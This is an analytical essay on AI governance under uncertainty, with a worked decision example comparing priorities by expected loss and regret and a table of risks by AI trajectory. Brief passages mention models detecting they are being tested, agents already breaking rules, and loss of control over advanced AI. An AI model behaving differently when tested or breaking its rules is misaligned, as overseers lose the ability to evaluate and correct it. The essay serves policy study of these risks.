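If evidence takes two years, an agreement takes three more and the harm begins in four, governments that wait for the evidence before negotiating will be a year late. They can get evidence sooner by testing models and collecting incident reports, or shorten the time an agreement takes by building inspection tools before they need them.

Evidence about AI arrives slowly, partly because developers design many of the safety tests and choose which results to share. Models may also have memorised a test's answers, or may detect that they are being tested. The panel nevertheless calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It suggests more realistic tests, better ways to examine what happens inside models, and monitoring after release.

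The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that acting early can entrench measures that don't work. A rule that works at first can also become outdated, as a fixed compute limit does when algorithms improve.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that too high a standard of proof can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. If a government won't require developers to disclose incidents until someone proves that incidents are a serious problem, outsiders may never get the data to prove it. Casper and colleagues therefore want the first rules to make risks easier to find and study. Some researchers who disagree with them say that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence. The two positions are compatible if governments demand little proof before requiring an incident report and much more before banning a technology.

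People have demanded proof of present harms as well as future ones. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for an approach based on empirical evidence when he vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks. Jacob Helberg, before he joined the State Department, said there was no "massive evidence" of AI discrimination. Casper and colleagues show that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. That history is a reason to check who is asking for proof, but it doesn't make every such request dishonest.

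A clean safety record can be very weak evidence of safety. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times before it exploded in 1986. According to *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), NASA's managers aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100. If the engineers were right, there was still a 91% chance of nine safe flights. Those flights were therefore almost as likely with a dangerous shuttle as with a very safe one, and a few years without an AI disaster are not much stronger evidence of safety.

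### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how governments might choose before the evidence is clear. They can prioritize one of three things: wider access and resilience, verification and testing, or immediate restrictions on AI development. Each number is the total loss on one trajectory, including missed benefits, so lower is better.

| What comes first | Slowing | Continuing | Take-off | Expected loss at 40%, 50% and 10% |
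|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access and resilience | 5 | 14 | 100 | 19 |
| Verification and testing | 10 | 16 | 60 | 18 |
| Restricting development now | 30 | 28 | 20 | 28 |

Access and resilience bring the most benefit if AI progress slows or continues, but they do little to prevent a disaster in a take-off. Verification and testing divert some money from access and resilience, but they reduce the damage from a take-off. Restriction gives up much of AI's potential benefit, and the numbers are based for now on the assumption that it works.

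The expected loss is the sum of each loss multiplied by the probability of its trajectory. For verification and testing, it is 0.4 × 10 + 0.5 × 16 + 0.1 × 60 = 18, which is the lowest of the three expected losses by a small margin.

The result depends heavily on the probability of a take-off, p. If slowing and continuing share the remaining probability in the ratio 4 to 5, the expected losses are:

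- access and resilience: 10(1 − p) + 100p
- verification and testing: 13.3(1 − p) + 60p
- restriction: 28.9(1 − p) + 20p

Access and resilience are the best priorities when p is below about 8%, verification and testing when it is between 8% and 28%, and restriction when it is above 28%. People who agree about every loss in the table can therefore still disagree about what to do first if their estimates of p differ.

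The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier survey of economists gives probabilities close to those in the example. On average, economists gave slow progress 38.6%, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of accurate predictions, gave rapid progress 12.6%, and the public gave it 18.1%. If we treat rapid progress as a take-off, verification and testing come first under all three averages. But a quarter of the AI experts gave rapid progress 5% or less, and at those probabilities access and resilience would come first.

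The survey ended in February 2026, and opinions have been changing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that both groups expected AI to have a larger impact than they had nine months before. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that the longest time horizon at 80% success would be 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed. A ranking based on such forecasts needs to be revised regularly.

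### Choosing without probabilities

Some people think nobody can put a meaningful probability on a take-off, a situation researchers call deep uncertainty. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine climate and economics, describes two rules that don't need probabilities. One, the max-min rule, picks the option with the best worst case. In the example, it picks restriction, whose largest loss is 30, compared with 60 for verification and testing and 100 for access and resilience. According to the review, this rule is often too conservative because it ignores everything except the worst outcome.

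The other rule minimises the largest regret. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice for the trajectory that occurs. If AI takes off, restriction has the lowest loss, 20, so verification and testing have a regret of 60 − 20 = 40.

| What comes first | Regret: slowing | Regret: continuing | Regret: take-off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access and resilience | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
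| Verification and testing | 5 | 2 | 40 | 40 |
| Restricting development now | 25 | 14 | 0 | 25 |

This rule also favours restriction, even though restriction has by far the highest expected loss at the original probabilities. It gives a take-off the same weight whether its probability is 0.1% or 50%, which is useful if the probability is unknown but wasteful if there is good evidence that it is low.

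Climate researchers have used the rule. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compared policies across 100 versions of a climate-economy model and found that minimising the largest regret favours faster emissions cuts. Those models draw on decades of measurements, whereas nobody has measured the losses from an AI take-off. Emissions cuts also reduce warming somewhat even if only some countries make them, while a restriction on AI might achieve little if one country kept developing it.

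### What if restriction fails?

Suppose restriction fails in half of take-offs, perhaps because a state trains a model in secret, and the loss is 100 when it fails. Restriction's average loss in a take-off then rises from 20 to 60, the same as for verification and testing. Since restriction also has a larger loss if AI progress slows or continues, it no longer has an advantage on any trajectory. Its expected loss at the original probabilities rises to 32, and verification and testing have the lowest maximum regret, at 5.

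Under the regret rule, verification and testing overtake restriction once restriction fails more than about 19% of the time. A higher failure rate is easy to imagine, because governments are far from being able to check whether a limit is being followed.

This result depends on averaging success and failure within a take-off. A more cautious planner could treat a take-off in which restriction fails as a fourth trajectory. Restriction's largest regret would then be 40, the same as for verification and testing, so the ranking can depend on how the trajectories are defined.

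The example also treats the decision as final, although governments can change course. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends building the capacity to act early, expand measures quickly and adjust them as conditions change. Suppose testing gives enough warning of a take-off half the time, and governments that then switch to restriction reduce their loss from 60 to 30. Under verification and testing, the average loss from a take-off then falls to 45. Even if immediate restriction always worked, it would be the better choice only if the probability of a take-off exceeded 38%, rather than 28%. But the warning may not come, and Barnett thinks governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it.

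### Small chances of extreme loss

The example caps the loss at 100, but human extinction would be far worse than 100 times a minor setback. If every take-off loss in the original table were ten times as large, restriction would become the best choice once the probability of take-off reached just under 4%. With large enough losses, restriction would be the best choice even if take-off were very unlikely.

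Price defends part of this reasoning. He argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he thinks the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity should be no higher. Experts' median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, even with slow progress, is 8,000 times that figure. One figure is per flight and the other covers four years, but the gap is so large that this difference hardly matters.

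Critics compare such arguments to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands your wallet by threatening an unimaginably large disaster. If the size of a threat always outweighed its improbability, you would have to hand over the wallet. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor reject those probabilities, writing in *AI Snake Oil* (quoted by Casper and colleagues) that estimating the probability of a disaster from human-level AI "is not meaningful" because there are no past data.

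The lack of data is a good reason to distrust a precise figure, but it isn't evidence that the risk is close to zero. Data are also lacking on the harms of restriction, which could block a vaccine that would have stopped a pandemic or help a government to monopolise AI. Price's argument sets a low bar for investigating a danger, but choosing a remedy with serious downsides also requires estimating how much of the loss it would prevent, as in the formula above. If restriction fails half the time, multiplying all the take-off losses by ten doesn't strengthen the case for it, because its loss still equals that of verification and testing.

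Lawyers have a similar debate about precaution. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" to AI and concludes that the risk of the worst outcomes would justify regulation even without conclusive evidence or known probabilities. But Sunstein has criticised broad versions of the precautionary principle, because regulation can create risks of its own. The Anti-Catastrophe Principle therefore supports taking some action more strongly than it supports any particular rule.

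### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some campaigners object to the debate about extreme risks because they think it distracts from harms AI already causes. The journal *Nature* made this argument in a 2023 editorial, which Price criticises for dismissing the warnings of leading scientists.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the idea in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

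The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people considered more likely than existential ones throughout. One sign of distraction appeared in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment.

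This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make the public stop caring about present harms. But Hoes and Gilardi did not measure legislators' time, research grants or newspaper space. Distraction would do the most damage there, because these resources are harder to divide between two problems than public concern is. To test for this effect, researchers would have to track budgets and agendas before and after extreme risks became prominent.

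Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) find that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of them work for organisations that campaign or advise on communication, so they have a professional interest in which messages succeed. If they are right, people worried about extinction could win more support by also working on present harms. Requirements to report incidents and admit outside evaluators would serve both them and people worried mainly about present harms.

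### Problems and measures by trajectory

An OECD expert group lists ten priority risks, including sophisticated cyberattacks, concentration of power, accidents in critical systems, and worse inequality and poverty. The table shows how such problems change with the trajectory, and where the main measures against them would help.

| Problem | Slowing | Continuing | Take-off | Main measures | Where they help | Main conflict |
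|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal access | Many people can't use existing tools | Each new model can widen the gap | More to gain, but little time to build | Electricity, skills, local testing | Mostly slowing and continuing | Open-weight models also help attackers |
| Cyberattacks | Existing models are already dangerous | Attackers gain new abilities | Attacks may be too fast for people | Software fixes, shared warnings | All | Few |
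| Engineered pandemics | Attackers still need laboratory skill | AI may replace more of that skill | New pathogens may outpace defences | DNA-order checks, protective equipment, early detection | All | Few |
| Lost wages and tax revenue | Mainly entry-level jobs | Many office jobs | Most cognitive work | Rules for taxing profits across borders | All, but most in a take-off | Countries with AI companies lose revenue |
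| Financial crash | Most likely, as profits disappoint | Possible if competition cuts prices | Less likely at first | Joint tests of lenders' exposure to AI | Mostly slowing | Few |
| Concentrated power | Dependence on a few suppliers | Gradual loss of influence | A small group could seize control | Outside audits, divided control of AI | All | More competition can intensify the race |
| Conflict between states | Rivalry over chips and markets | Faster military decisions | A small lead could be decisive | Hotlines, rules for incidents | All | Few |
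| Loss of control | Agents already break rules | Oversight becomes harder | Failure could be permanent | Independent testing | All | Developers' secrets |
| Loss of control | As above | As above | As above | Limits on development | Only take-off, if they work | Delayed benefits, less independent access |

Measures that help on every trajectory are the easiest to justify, because governments don't have to agree on a forecast first. They also protect against disasters that experts consider likely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of risks, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The panel most often expected the cause to be AI errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, and power companies and hospitals can prepare for both. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026)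 argues that AI governance concentrates too heavily on prevention and doesn't take the possibility of failure seriously enough, so extra money may achieve the most if it goes to plans for responding.

A measure can help on every trajectory and still not be enough on some of them. Software fixes reduce the damage from a hacking agent, but they don't give anyone control over a system that is better than people at finding new flaws. A government that funded only the uncontroversial measures could be unprepared for the worst trajectory, even if it were well prepared for all the others.

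Some measures that seem to conflict are compatible. The UN panel reports that models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little digital text than in English, so a fund for access could also improve safety by paying for tests in those languages.

The conflict over open-weight models is harder to avoid. Governments could restrict only the models that show dangerous abilities in tests before release, but they would have to keep revising the threshold as small models improved.

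Control over chips creates a similar problem, because Barnett's plan for small buyers to rent computing power would leave poorer countries dependent on foreign suppliers. Those countries could demand, in return for accepting inspections, an enforceable promise that nobody would cut them off in a trade dispute.
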